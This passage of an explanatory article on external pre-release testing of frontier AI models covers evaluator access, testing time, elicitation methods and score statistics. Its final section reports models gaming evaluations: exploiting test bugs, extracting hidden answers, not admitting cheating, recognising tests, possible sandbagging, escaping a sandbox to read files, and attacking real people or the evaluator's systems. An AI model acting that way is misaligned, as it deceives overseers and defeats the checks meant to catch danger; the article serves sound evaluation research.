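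This demand for equal access is the most persuasive part of the case. If a developer's own staff need to steer the model before they trust a result, an outsider who can't steer it can't properly check that result. How much outside evaluators would find with white-box access is less clear. The best examples come from developers' own researchers, who know the model well, and a method for detecting unspoken awareness can itself be wrong. Apollo Research also has an interest in getting more access, because testing models is its business.

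Developers object to giving evaluators more access mainly because of security. Someone who can see a model's activations and gradients might be able to reconstruct parts of it, and an evaluator who works with several companies could unintentionally carry knowledge from one to another. Access keys can also be stolen. The key stolen from METR in 2026 worked only for public models, but the theft of a key to a helpful-only model could have caused far more damage. Developers also need staff to set up and supervise the access, often just before a launch.

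Much of this risk depends on how a developer provides access. With an API, the model's weights stay on the developer's servers, and temporary accounts and activity logs limit what an evaluator can do unnoticed. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) argues that evaluators can have deeper access under stronger security if they work on the developer's premises, although they may also come across more secrets by accident.

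Apollo Research suggests isolated test environments but leaves the technical details to future research. A developer can reasonably want to see a secure arrangement working before it shares activations, but it has less reason to refuse fine-tuning access or log-probabilities, which developers have provided before.

### How long evaluators have had

Developers and evaluators disclose the length of only some tests. Most of the figures below come from *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models* by miclchen, who gathered them with an AI model and spot-checked the results. The Opus 4.5 system card confirms the eight-day figure for UK AISI, and METR's reports confirm when it got access to GPT-4.5 and GPT-5.

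| Model | Release | Evaluator | Disclosed time |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| o1-preview | September 2024 | METR | 6 days |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | METR | About a week for most of the work |
| GPT-4.5 | February 2025 | METR | 7 days, with an earlier checkpoint |
| o3 and o4-mini | April 2025 | METR | 15 days according to OpenAI, three weeks according to METR |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | METR | Three weeks |
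| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | September 2025 | UK AISI | A week or less |
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max | November 2025 | METR | Two weeks |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | UK AISI | 8 days |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | CAISI | One week |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | UK AISI | 3 working days |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | CAISI | One week |
| GPT-5.5 | April 2026 | SecureBio | 8 days, across two checkpoints |

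The usual reference point for testing time is the EU Code's 20 business days. The AI Evaluator Forum's AEF-1 standard says evaluators often need at least that long for "substantially novel systems". It also requires enough technical access to assess what the evaluator is meant to measure. Neither document sets 20 days as a universal minimum, since a small update may need less.

METR's evaluation of GPT-5 came closest to AL1's time requirement of 20 business days. METR received its first checkpoint on 10 July 2025, 20 business days before the launch on 7 August, but had used only 17 of those days when it shared preliminary results on 1 August. UK AISI had three working days with Opus 4.6, 15% of the requirement. By these figures, none of the evaluations in the table clearly met even AL1's time requirement.

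The testing times in the table may not be typical, because many developers don't disclose how long their evaluators had. Outside testing continued in autumn 2026. OpenAI used external jailbreak testers for GPT-6 Astra, and Anthropic reports that a partner saw Mythos 5.1 exploit a flaw in its test environment to read files outside that environment. These accounts don't show how long the testers had. UK AISI had no testing time with Mythos 5.1 before its release.

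### What a week leaves out, and why a longer test can miss the final model

In a week, evaluators can run tests they already have, try some prompts and look for obvious weaknesses. Charnock and colleagues say that even three weeks is usually too short to design new tests, adapt old ones, build a special scaffold or repeat failed runs. Apollo Research, for example, declined to give a formal assessment of Opus 4.6 because the experiments it wanted to run would have taken too long to develop.

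A hypothetical team has five working days and a set of tests that takes two days to run. It spends Monday getting its access to the model working and runs the tests on Tuesday and Wednesday. On Thursday, the staff read the transcripts and discover that a broken tool spoiled a fifth of the tasks. They fix the tool that evening and repeat the affected tasks on Friday, when the report is also due. They have no time to improve the prompts or investigate a surprising result. With 20 days, they could have repeated the tasks and still had time for both.

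A longer window also means that the developer has to supervise the work for longer and may have to delay the release. And if the developer keeps training the model during those four weeks, the evaluator's findings may no longer describe it. The Opus 4.5 snapshot that UK AISI tested refused slightly more harmless requests than the released model and mentioned being tested slightly less often. UK AISI found no sabotage of safety research in the snapshot. Anthropic expected the same result for the released model because its own tests showed no significant change in such behaviour, so readers have to rely on Anthropic's comparison for that model.

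The best compromise is to begin testing on an early checkpoint and keep the last few days for the release candidate, so that the evaluator can repeat the tests whose results are most likely to have changed. The evaluator can also build and debug its tests on public models beforehand, so that it doesn't spend its access period fixing them. The agreement should require the developer to report any further training and to allow more time if the model changes substantially.

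## Measuring what the model can do

Evaluators with access to a model need to turn a broad worry, for example that it could help someone attack a computer network, into a measurement that another team could repeat. The fullest early account of how to do this comes from US AISI and UK AISI, which tested an upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet before its release in October 2024. The scores are long out of date, but testers still follow much the same steps.

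### From a feared harm to a score

Testers start by stating the harm and the abilities someone would need to cause it. For hacking, UK AISI listed nine skills and tested six. It reported that it had not tested social engineering, malicious code or knowledge of critical infrastructure. Readers need to know this because a low score on finding vulnerabilities does not show how well a model writes phishing emails.

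The next step is to choose tasks that require those abilities. UK AISI used 47 "capture the flag" challenges, in which an agent has to break into a system and find a hidden string of characters. Fifteen came from a public competition, which provided information on how hard people had found them. Specialists wrote the other 32 privately to reduce the risk that the solutions were in the model's training data. Many challenges of this kind have since become too easy for models. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) drops the company's own set of challenges and adds a test that uses only vulnerabilities that became public after Astra's training data cutoff.

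A score also needs a baseline. For biology, US AISI used a public question set called LAB-Bench, which PhD-level experts had already answered. Only the experts could skip questions, so US AISI gave them the score of a random guess for each one they skipped. An earlier model can also serve as the baseline. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 5 in July 2026, it judged the new model partly by comparing it with Fable 5, which it had already assessed and found more capable overall. Using an earlier model saves time, but any mistake in its assessment carries over to the new one.

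Then the testers build the scaffold. The two institutes used the same kind of loop as Kinniment and colleagues, with a command line, a Python interpreter, file-editing tools and, for hacking, reverse-engineering software. On Cybench, a public set of 40 hacking challenges, each attempt was limited to 100 messages. Halving that limit lowered Sonnet's success rate by less than 1%, so raising it somewhat would probably not have helped much with this scaffold.

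Staff did elicitation before running the full test. They ran a separate development set of tasks, read the transcripts, and fixed prompts and tools that were limiting the model's performance. The right tools can make a large difference. With Python and some biology software, Sonnet did slightly better than human experts on questions about DNA and protein sequences, though the same tools had no clear effect on questions about cloning DNA.

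Testers now use far more computing power for elicitation. OpenAI runs capability tests at a model's maximum reasoning effort, and safety tests at the lowest setting because most people use something close to it. In one test, the company asked Astra to break into a widely used browser, with up to 64 copies of the model working as subagents. Astra produced a working attack in 29 hours, but the build it attacked turned out to lack some of the usual protections. Adapting the attack to the official release took another 12 hours. OpenAI would have missed this ability if it had limited the test to 100 messages.

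US AISI ran every Cybench challenge ten times. Sonnet succeeded in 26.5% of all attempts (Pass@1) and solved 32.5% of the challenges at least once in ten attempts (Pass@10). The two measures can differ greatly for a single task. A model that succeeds at a task 20% of the time has an 89% chance of at least one success in ten independent attempts.

Pass@10 is a suitable measure when an attacker can retry freely and recognise success. If repeated attempts might set off an alarm, Pass@1 is more suitable, and OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) gives that reason for reporting Pass@1, averaged over three runs, on a set of attacks against web applications.

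Grading is easiest when a program can check the result, but people still need to read some transcripts. UK AISI found that its agent had sometimes retrieved the right string but submitted it in the wrong format because the prompt was ambiguous. It counted those attempts as successes and rewrote the prompt. US AISI scored tasks without a simple right answer, such as improving a machine-learning model, on a scale from 0% for the starting point to 100% for the best human result. Sonnet averaged 57%, compared with 48% for the best of the other models tested.

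The last step is to report the uncertainty. The institutes scored each task, then calculated the standard error by dividing the standard deviation of those scores by the square root of the number of tasks. The standard error estimates how much the average might have changed with a different sample of tasks. On Cybench, the new Sonnet scored 26.5%, with a standard error of 6.6 points, and the old one scored 25.3%, so US AISI rightly concluded that it could not tell the two models apart.

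### Question sets

A set of questions is quick to run and easy to repeat. SecureBio's Virology Capabilities Test has 322 questions, some with images, about practical problems in virology laboratories. Each question comes with four to ten statements, and the model gets credit only if it picks every true statement and no false one. Guessing rarely works, since five statements allow 31 selections.

Thirty-six virologists averaged 22.1% on the test. OpenAI's warning threshold is 31%, roughly the score that the top fifth of those experts reached. Before its launch, Astra scored 55.8% in OpenAI's testing and 57.8% in SecureBio's.

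Part of such a gap can come from how evaluators score refusals. OpenAI's 55.8% counts refusals as wrong answers. When OpenAI counts them as correct to get a cautious upper limit, the score rises to 63.1%, which implies that Astra refused about 7% of the questions. SecureBio excludes refused questions. Doing the same with OpenAI's figures would give about 60%, assuming that none of the refused answers had earned credit.

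On this test, Astra passes the threshold however OpenAI scores refusals. On another OpenAI set, 60 questions about hands-on knowledge needed to make biological weapons, the result depends on the scoring. The threshold was 80%, and Astra scored 63% with refusals counted as wrong and 90% with refusals counted as right. Testing a helpful-only version would avoid the problem.

The error bar on a test score can leave out the uncertainty that comes from the choice of questions. SecureBio gave OpenAI's earlier GPT-5.5 the virology test at least ten times and reported 52.0% ± 0.3%. That range is so narrow that it must reflect only how much the score varied when the model answered the same questions again. Accounting for the choice of the 322 questions, the standard error could be as high as 2.8 points. The narrow range is useful for checking whether two versions differ on this exact test, but it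 overstates how precisely the test measures the model's knowledge of virology.

### Expert probing and trials with novices

Experts can ask follow-up questions and notice abilities that nobody thought to include in a test. SecureBio had three specialists with PhDs spend about 22 hours talking to pre-release versions of GPT-5.5. These versions already had refusal training, and two of the specialists struggled to establish how much the model knew about their own fields because it kept refusing.

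SecureBio's experts had access to a helpful-only version of GPT-5.6 Sol. SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report* concludes that the model gave experts meaningful help with tasks that could serve either legitimate or harmful research, but still needed people to make up for its poor judgement. The results of probing depend heavily on who asks the questions, so another team might reach a different view after the same number of hours.

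OpenAI surveys the experts so that their opinions are easier to compare. Those who tested a helpful-only GPT-5 scored how much it would help someone like themselves and how much it would help a novice. The novice score is partly a guess, because experts find it hard to imagine what a beginner would fail to understand.

A trial with novices directly measures how much the model helps them. The testers randomly divide the participants into two groups and give both the same task. One group can use only the internet, and the other can also use the model. Graders then score everyone's work without knowing who had the model. The difference between the groups' scores is called the uplift.

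Anthropic ran a similar trial before releasing Claude Opus 4 in May 2025. Participants had to plan how to acquire a biological weapon, and those with only the internet scored 25%. Anthropic's threshold for significant additional risk was five times that score, which Ho and Berg (2025) pointed out in *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk* is 125%. If scores were capped at 100%, a model could not have reached the threshold even by helping every novice get a perfect score. Anthropic did not publish the scoring range, so outsiders could not tell whether the threshold was a mistake.

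Small trials also leave a lot of uncertainty. Suppose scores within each group have a standard deviation of 20 points. The 95% margin of error on the difference between the group averages is about 18 points with ten people in each group, and under 6 with 100 in each. Recruiting 200 people for a task about biological weapons takes much longer than most evaluators have before a launch.

### Simulated attacks

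A hacking test can require an agent to carry out a whole attack on simulated systems rather than solve separate puzzles. Before Astra's release, the security company Irregular tested it this way in environments without public internet access. Astra solved nine of Irregular's ten long attack scenarios at least once, with an average success rate of 59%. GPT-5.6 Sol solved six, with an average of 27%.

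An attack that works 59% of the time on average is still unreliable, but that offers little protection if the attacker can try again. Irregular also tested Astra on 226 challenges involving real software and hardware. OpenAI reports that Astra solved 86 of them and Sol solved 34. Neither model solved any of the seven hardest, which Irregular calls Elite.

If an agent fails a task, testers can find out how much help it would have needed. In 2024, UK AISI gave Sonnet hints, or had a person step in when it got stuck. In the DNS Cache Poisoning task, which required redirecting victims to the wrong address, Sonnet found the devices on the network and made a correct plan once it understood the goal, but could not carry it out. Its automated score on the task was zero, but a model in this position might already be useful to an attacker who has the missing skill.

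### Long software tasks and the time horizon

METR introduced the 50% time horizon in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), using tasks that it had first timed skilled people doing. Training a simple classifier takes a person about 45 minutes, for example, and training a robust image model takes about four hours, according to The Decoder. To calculate the horizon, the testers fit a logistic curve, an S-shaped curve that runs from nearly certain success to nearly certain failure:

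p(t) = 1 / (1 + e^(−β × log₂(h / t)))

Here p(t) is the chance of success on a task that takes a person time t, and h is the 50% time horizon. When t equals h, the logarithm is zero and the formula gives a 50% chance of success. The parameter β sets how quickly that chance falls each time the task length doubles. The formula uses a logarithm so that the step from one hour to two counts the same as the step from eight hours to 16.

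In this invented example, a model tries 60 different tasks, ten of each length.

| Time a person needs | Successes | Success rate on the fitted curve |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 15 minutes | 9 of 10 | 94% |
| 30 minutes | 9 of 10 | 86% |
| 1 hour | 7 of 10 | 71% |
| 2 hours | 5 of 10 | 49% |
| 4 hours | 3 of 10 | 28% |
| 8 hours | 1 of 10 | 13% |

A program tries many pairs of values for h and β and keeps the pair that makes the observed successes and failures most likely. Here that pair is h = 1.94 hours and β = 0.92, so the time horizon is about 1 hour 56 minutes. With a horizon of one hour and the same β, these results would be about 40 times less likely.

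Readers can check the fit by hand for the four-hour tasks. Dividing 1.94 by 4 gives 0.485, whose base-2 logarithm is −1.04. Multiplying by 0.92 gives −0.96, for which the formula gives a 28% chance of success.

The same curve gives the 80% horizon, the task length at which the model succeeds four times out of five. For p to be 0.8, β × log₂(h / t) must equal the natural logarithm of 4, which is 1.39. Dividing by β (0.92) gives 1.51 doublings, so the 80% horizon is 2.84 times shorter than the 50% horizon, or about 41 minutes.

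Real models can have much flatter curves. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours* gives a 50% horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes and an 80% horizon of only 27 minutes, which corresponds to a β of about 0.4. That model could complete some very long tasks but failed fairly often on short ones. The 80% figure is therefore more useful to a manager who needs dependable work, and the 50% figure to someone worried about what a model might occasionally manage.

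In the invented example, a standard approximation gives a 95% interval of about 1.2 to 3.1 hours. The interval is wide because the estimate is based on only 60 tasks. Published intervals are even wider. For example, METR estimated a time horizon of 2 hours 42 minutes for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, with a range from 1 hour 15 minutes to 5 hours 50 minutes.

The interval widens quickly as a model nears the limit of the test. To find where the model's success rate falls, testers need tasks that it usually fails, and they have few that take a person days. METR estimated 11.3 hours for GPT-5.6 Sol, with a 95% interval from 5 to 40 hours, when it counted attempts to cheat as failures, but it did not trust the result. An evaluator in the same position needs to build longer tasks, because repeating the existing ones won't show where the model begins to fail.

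### What zero successes can show

Testers often see no successes at all, but the model may still be able to do the task. If the true chance of success is p, the chance of n failures in a row is (1 − p)^n. Setting this equal to 5% gives the highest p that is still reasonably compatible with the result. For small p, the answer is close to 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3. This makes 3/n an approximate 95% upper bound on the success rate.

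| Attempts, all failed | Upper bound from 3/n | Exact upper bound |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 10 | 30% | 26% |
| 30 | 10% | 9.5% |
| 100 | 3% | 3.0% |
| 300 | 1% | 1.0% |

Ten failed attempts are weak evidence that a model can't do a task. On Cybench, Sonnet failed all ten attempts at a challenge called GlacierExchange, which took the first human team nine minutes to solve. Sonnet's true success rate could still have been as high as 26%. Another model solved the challenge once in ten attempts, and with slightly worse luck it would have scored zero too.

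The rule applies to Irregular's seven Elite challenges only if they are a fair sample of similar ones. If they are, the upper limit on Astra's success rate on that kind of challenge is 35% by the exact formula. Astra solved none of the seven, but so small a sample shows little about how it would do on others.

Testers can pool failures across tasks to get a tighter upper bound on the success rate only if they chose the tasks before seeing the results. Sonnet never solved 27 of the 40 Cybench challenges, failing 270 attempts in total, and dividing 3 by 270 gives about 1%. That figure isn't a valid upper bound, because those 27 challenges were picked out after the model had failed them.

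The more often an attacker can try, the lower the bound needs to be. If the true success rate is 1% per attempt, someone who makes 300 attempts has a 95% chance of at least one success. An ability that testers never saw in 300 runs could therefore still be dangerous if an attacker can retry easily and failures have no consequences.

The bound also covers only the model, prompt and scaffold that the testers used, however many runs they make.

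### Fine-tuning as a way to find hidden ability

Prompts can fail to bring out an ability the model has. The model may refuse, get the task's format wrong, or answer like an average person when it could answer like an expert. Fine-tuning is stronger because it changes the model itself, and it may bring out an ability that no prompt had revealed.

In *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models*, Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues (2024) tested whether further training can recover abilities that a model hides. They trained models to do well at a task only when the prompt contained a password, and to imitate a much weaker model otherwise. Training on a few high-quality examples was often enough to recover the ability fully without the password, and training on one hidden ability could bring back others. Reinforcement learning often worked too, even without examples of good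 answers.

The result supports using fine-tuning in safety tests, but the researchers had hidden the abilities themselves and knew what good answers looked like. Testers may not have good examples to train on if the hidden ability exceeds what their own experts can do. A model that came to hide an ability on its own might also resist training in ways that these models did not.

Fine-tuning can also add knowledge, so a model that does better after training on biology protocols may have had the knowledge already or gained it during the test. Testers can partly separate the two by first training the model only to stop refusing, measuring it, and then training it on the biology data and measuring it again. The distinction matters most for a closed model that users can't fine-tune. With an open-weight model, which anyone can download and train, an attacker can get the ability either way.

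OpenAI fine-tuned gpt-oss, released in August 2025, the way an attacker might. It had METR and other outsiders review this work instead of repeating it, because few of them could train a model on that scale. A low score from an evaluator with less computing power and experience might have reflected poor training rather than the model's limits.

According to METR (2025), the outside reviewers first read a draft of the method, a detailed description of the training data, and transcripts from a trial run on another model, o4-mini. They also met with OpenAI's researchers to ask questions. METR then made 17 recommendations, six of them urgent, before OpenAI ran the final experiments on gpt-oss, so OpenAI could still act on them.

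Several recommendations concerned ProtocolQA, a test of whether a model can find the mistake in a laboratory procedure. OpenAI's o3 had already beaten the expert baseline on the company's other three biology tests, so the result on this one could determine whether a model counted as highly capable. METR asked for training data closer to the test, and OpenAI added procedures that o3 had inserted errors into. METR also asked for robustness checks. An earlier version of the test had overestimated performance, so OpenAI fixed it and reran all the models. To separate refusals from lack of ability, OpenAI published results for a version of the model trained only not to refuse.

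OpenAI counted nine of the 17 recommendations as adopted. METR counted eight and considered one more, a request for clear criteria for calling a model highly capable, only partly addressed. OpenAI replied that it had registered thresholds in advance, but it did not share them. The *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) concludes that the fine-tuned model stayed below the High level in both biology and hacking. Without the thresholds, outsiders can check how OpenAI got its scores but not how it drew that conclusion from them.

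The review was a sensible use of the outsiders' time, and it improved the experiments. It provided weaker evidence than repeating them would have, because METR relied on OpenAI to run the training and report the results correctly. The review was also narrow. It considered only recommendations that could be carried out within 14 business days, and it left out actors with more resources than OpenAI had assumed, such as a biology start-up that retrains the model heavily and then releases its own version.

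### Do the biology tests measure real risk?

Even a well-run test may measure the wrong thing. Ho and Berg, writing for the research organisation Epoch AI, examined the biology evaluations of eight developers and found that public question sets were the most common kind. Models had quickly reached expert level on most of them, but it was unclear what this meant for someone trying to make a weapon. In ProtocolQA, for example, the errors in the procedures are artificial, and a real attacker could look up the correct version.

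Two of the objections that Ho and Berg discuss are harder to fix with better questions. Laboratory work takes physical skill that people learn by doing, and a text-based test can't measure whether a novice has it. Making a virus also requires a well-equipped laboratory, which is expensive and hard to acquire unnoticed. Even with a model that scores 100% on every question set, a novice could still lack the skill and the laboratory.

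Ho and Berg nevertheless thought Anthropic was largely justified in adding stronger protections to Claude Opus 4. In their view, a low score is reassuring because a model that can't answer the questions is unlikely to be much help. A high score is ambiguous, but it means the developer can no longer rule out the danger. They also noted that many people already have access to laboratories, and that virologists don't regard hands-on skill as clearly more important than the other obstacles.

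This is a good argument for precautions, and OpenAI uses its scores this way. OpenAI treats Astra as highly capable in biology because it scored above the threshold on three of four tests, though the company acknowledges that laboratory trials might change that conclusion. But the argument doesn't support the claim that Astra would enable a novice to make a weapon, and neither does a score "above expert level" in a system card.

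Testers have also tried to make their tests more realistic. Mueller and Donoughe (2026), in *SecureBio AI*, describe a shift from testing whether a model knows biology to testing whether it meaningfully expands people's ability to do harm. SecureBio now has agents do computer-based work, such as rebuilding a biological AI tool from the paper that describes it. The tools rebuilt by Astra's helpful-only version averaged 83% of the originals' performance.

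OpenAI has started asking models to predict the results of unpublished experiments. A model can't have memorised these results, which removes one weakness of the older tests. In one test, the model predicts how well three newly studied bat coronaviruses enter cells that carry receptors from different mammals. Astra scored 0.42 and a helpful-only version scored 0.45, against a threshold of 0.75 that OpenAI set after surveying 14 outside experts. OpenAI concedes that the experiment is a proxy for weapon design and is less relevant to a threat.

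Trials in a real laboratory would address more of the criticism. Ho and Berg suggest running them regularly, perhaps every six months, because running them for every release would be expensive. A trial could still overstate the danger if it gives novices a simple task and a fully equipped laboratory, or understate what a determined group would achieve in a year if it lasts a few weeks.

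## Recognising a result that cannot be trusted

A well-run test can still produce a score that means very little. The model may cheat, recognise the test, deliberately underperform or refuse to answer, and the test may be faulty or too easy. Some of these problems raise the score and others lower it, so an evaluator can't allow for all of them just by reading the score cautiously.

### Three time horizons for GPT-5.6 Sol

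METR's test of GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026 shows how badly cheating can damage a measurement. METR gave the model its standard set of software tasks. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* reports that there are over 100 of these tasks, which take people from a few minutes to a whole day. METR detected more cheating from Sol than from any public model it had tested with the same kind of scaffold.

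METR counts it as cheating when a model exploits a bug in the test environment or uses a strategy that the task doesn't allow. In one task, Sol used its intermediate submissions to get information about hidden tests. In another, it extracted hidden source code that revealed the expected answer. METR normally marks such attempts as failures, but this time it also calculated the time horizon in two other ways.

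| How METR treated the cheating attempts | 50% time horizon | 95% interval |
| --- | --- | --- |
| As failures (its standard method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discarded | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As successes | Beyond 270 hours | Not given |

A strong model fails mainly on long tasks, so those tasks largely determine where the fitted curve falls to a 50% success rate. If the model also cheats mainly on long tasks, the result can change a lot depending on how a few cheating attempts are scored.

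Suppose that in the earlier invented example of 60 tasks, three of the model's seven failures at four hours and five of its nine at eight hours were attempts to cheat.

| Cheating attempts | Four-hour successes | Eight-hour successes | 50% time horizon |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| As failures | 3 of 10 | 1 of 10 | 1.9 hours |
| Discarded | 3 of 7 | 1 of 5 | 2.4 hours |
| As successes | 6 of 10 | 6 of 10 | 7.8 hours |

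The eight cheating attempts are only 13% of the total, but counting them as successes quadruples the horizon. Sol's estimate changed by a factor of more than 20. With the cheating counted as success, there were presumably too few failures on the long tasks to show the limit of the model's ability, so the curve reached 50% far beyond the longest task in the set. When METR discarded the attempts, it had no data for several informative long tasks. The upper end of that interval, 11,400 hours, is more than five years of full-time work.

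Each way of handling cheating has its own bias. Marking it as failure can understate the model's ability, because a model that takes a shortcut might also have been able to complete the task properly. Marking it as success gives the model credit for work it didn't do. Discarding the attempts can also skew the result, because the tasks a model cheats on may well be harder than the rest. METR did not consider any of the three figures a robust measurement.

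METR still had to judge whether Sol was dangerously capable. It considered the long-term trend in AI capabilities together with other benchmark scores OpenAI had shared, and concluded that Sol was not far ahead of the best existing models at software and research tasks. It therefore did not believe that Sol could fully automate AI research or had reached OpenAI's Critical threshold for AI self-improvement.

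That was a reasonable conclusion if the model was still far from the threshold, since even a rough estimate can show that a model is well below it. But a trend can't show whether a new model departs from it, and the developer supplied the benchmark scores. The same evidence would be too weak to support that conclusion about a model close to the threshold.

METR was also somewhat reassured that Sol misbehaved so openly. OpenAI had caught incidents through its own monitoring and reported them, which suggested to METR that the company would notice more worrying tendencies too. But catching obvious cheating is weak evidence that anyone would catch careful cheating. METR acknowledged that it might worry more if later models misbehave much less, because they could have learned to avoid detection. It said a traditional pre-release test can't rule this out.

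### How evaluators catch cheating

UK AISI used an automated monitor to look for cheating in its own hacking tests. The monitor is a language model that reads the full record of another model's reasoning and actions. Each of the five models tried to cheat in some of its 475 runs, according to Help Net Security's *AI models cheat on cybersecurity evaluations, then fail to admit it* (2026). Some searched the internet for solutions, and some attacked systems unrelated to the task. More capable models did not cheat more often, so UK AISI thinks the way a developer trains a model has a large influence on whether it cheats.

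Asking a model whether it cheated is not a reliable check. UK AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* reports that models did not consistently admit what they had done, and said it was wrong less than half the time. Some may have misunderstood the rules. The models' written reasoning didn't always reveal the cheating either. Claude Opus 4.7 rarely wrote any reasoning for the step where it cheated, because it decides how much to write. In other cases, a model considered in writing whether an action would be cheating and then did it anyway.

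UK AISI therefore also has people read transcripts for every capability test it publishes. To the best of its knowledge, no undetected cheating has inflated those results. It treats the monitor's counts as minimums because the monitor can miss cases.

Evaluators can also make cheating less likely. METR believes that the wording of the task and the scaffold's prompts affect how often a model cheats, so stating the rules clearly may help. After finding an exploit, an evaluator should close it and repeat the affected tasks. If there isn't time, the evaluator can publish the score under each way of treating the affected runs, as METR did, to show how much the choice matters.

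### When the model recognises the test

Zvi Mowshowitz explains in *Claude Opus 4.6* that Apollo Research declined to assess the model formally. The model remarked so often that it was probably in a test that Apollo needed more time to reach a conclusion. Apollo's chief executive, Marius Hobbhahn, said it was getting harder to tell a genuinely aligned model from one "merely responding to the test". Declining was the right decision, because a favourable result would have looked reassuring in the system card even though nobody could have said what it meant.

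The problem has grown since then. UK AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that in 96% of cases, a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation. This doesn't show that the model was certain, or that it behaved differently as a result. The figure also needs to be compared with the rate in ordinary use, because a model that considers this equally often with real users isn't distinguishing them from tests. But if the model considers it in nearly every test, the tests can't show how it behaves when it doesn't.

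A model that rarely mentions being in a test may still have noticed. Opus 4.6 mentioned it less often than Opus 4.5 did, yet UK AISI found that it was better at recognising a test when asked. Apollo found that GPT-5.6 Sol made far fewer such remarks than GPT-5.5. Sol may have been worse at spotting tests, or it may have spotted them without saying so.

### Why this weakens tests of behaviour more than tests of ability

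Recognising a test does not give a model an ability it lacks. If a model writes a working exploit without cheating, it can write exploits, whether or not it thought it was being tested. A model that recognises a test may hold back and score lower, but a real success is still good evidence of ability.

Behaviour is different, because it may depend on whether the model thinks someone is watching or could get hurt. Good behaviour in a test that the model has recognised is therefore weak evidence of how it will behave elsewhere.

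Bad behaviour is stronger evidence. During a UK AISI hacking test in July 2026, Anthropic's Mythos 5 tried to attack real people who had no part in the task. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) recreated the situation in simulations. The model often used invalid arguments to conclude that its targets were simulated. It also frequently attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people. The researchers recommend treating bad behaviour as important evidence even when the model's reasoning describes the situation as a simulation.

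Awareness of being tested can also make a model look worse than it is. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* describes a study in which models with high rates of "metagaming" (roughly, thinking about the test instead of the task) respected warnings more often in real use than in comparable tests. Models that did better in the tests still tended to do better in real use. A behaviour test may therefore rank models correctly but give the wrong rate of misbehaviour for each, so a comparison between two models deserves more trust than a claim that one of them misbehaves 1% of the time.

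An evaluator with access to a model's internals can try to suppress the model's awareness of being tested. When Anthropic did this with Opus 4.6, the model became modestly more willing to cooperate with misuse and harmful instructions. But according to Mowshowitz, the method mainly reduced the awareness that the model put into words and had little effect on unspoken awareness.

Evaluators can also use real conversations, which contain fewer signs of a test. Before Sol's release, OpenAI took ChatGPT conversations with GPT-5.5 and had Sol write the last reply instead. To check the method, it ran the same simulation with GPT-5.5 and compared the simulated rates of disallowed content with the rates in real use. The two typically differed by a factor of about 1.2.

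Real conversations also allow testing at a scale that can reveal rare problems. In simulations based on OpenAI employees' coding tasks, Sol did something a reasonable user would strongly object to in about one task in 400. Outsiders need the developer's help to use this method because the developer holds the conversations. The method also works less well for agents, because mistakes in a simulated tool's responses can reveal that the environment is artificial.

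### Sandbagging, and refusals that look like inability

Sandbagging does the most damage in tests for dangerous abilities, where a low score reassures people. UK AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* (December 2025) found that models could sometimes sandbag when prompted, but found no evidence yet that they did so spontaneously, according to the law firm CMS's *Are AI models deliberately underperforming to evade control?* (2026). That finding is a year old, and a model that sandbagged well would leave little evidence.

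An evaluator with access to transcripts can check them for sandbagging, as Anthropic did with Opus 4.6. It randomly sampled 1,000 transcripts from its dangerous-capability tests, covering the final snapshot, two partly trained ones and a helpful-only version. Claude Sonnet 4.5 graded each transcript for refusals, deliberate mistakes and unhelpful answers. Researchers then read the suspicious ones and found no explicit sandbagging.

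Finding no cases in 1,000 transcripts puts the rate below about 0.3% by the 3/n rule, but only for sandbagging that the grader could recognise. Anthropic conceded that this check could easily miss subtle sandbagging if the model didn't put it into words. Anthropic also looked at tests on which later checkpoints did much worse than earlier ones, and found harmless explanations.

Mowshowitz suggests comparing dangerous abilities with related harmless ones. If a model improves at ordinary biology but not at weapons-related biology, someone should find out why. The explanation may be innocent. For example, Anthropic chose not to train Claude Opus 5 on hacking tasks. Mowshowitz writes in *Claude Opus 5* that this is part of the reason the model is weaker than Mythos 5 at hacking. When the comparison leaves doubt, fine-tuning is a stronger check.

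An explicit refusal is usually easier to recognise than a vague or thin answer, which may mean either that the model is withholding information or that it can't do better. A helpful-only version can help with both problems. Anthropic used such a version of Claude Opus 5.5 to test how well the model could plan and run a simulated covert influence campaign. It did better than Opus 5 and slightly worse than Mythos 5.1. Refusals could easily have distorted this comparison.

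### Faulty tasks and graders

UK AISI once accidentally gave a model an unsolvable hacking task. The model kept trying, and ran code on an outside service to try to get into UK AISI's own systems, which set off a security alert. The attempt did no damage, but it could have succeeded against less secure systems. An unsolvable task lowers every model's score and may push models towards cheating. The usual sign is that every model fails it, including models that solve harder tasks. Evaluators can prevent most such cases by checking first that each task can be completed, either by a person or with a prepared solution.

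Sometimes a benchmark marks a correct answer as a failure because its answer key is wrong, or at least too narrow. In *Claude Opus 4.5*, Mowshowitz describes a benchmark that expected the model to refuse customers' requests for certain changes. The model found a way to help within the written policy, and the benchmark counted this as a failure. Anthropic called the model's approach creative problem solving, and found that the behaviour disappeared when the policy stated its purpose more clearly. Whether such an action is cheating depends on what the rules said, so an evaluator should check them before blaming the model.

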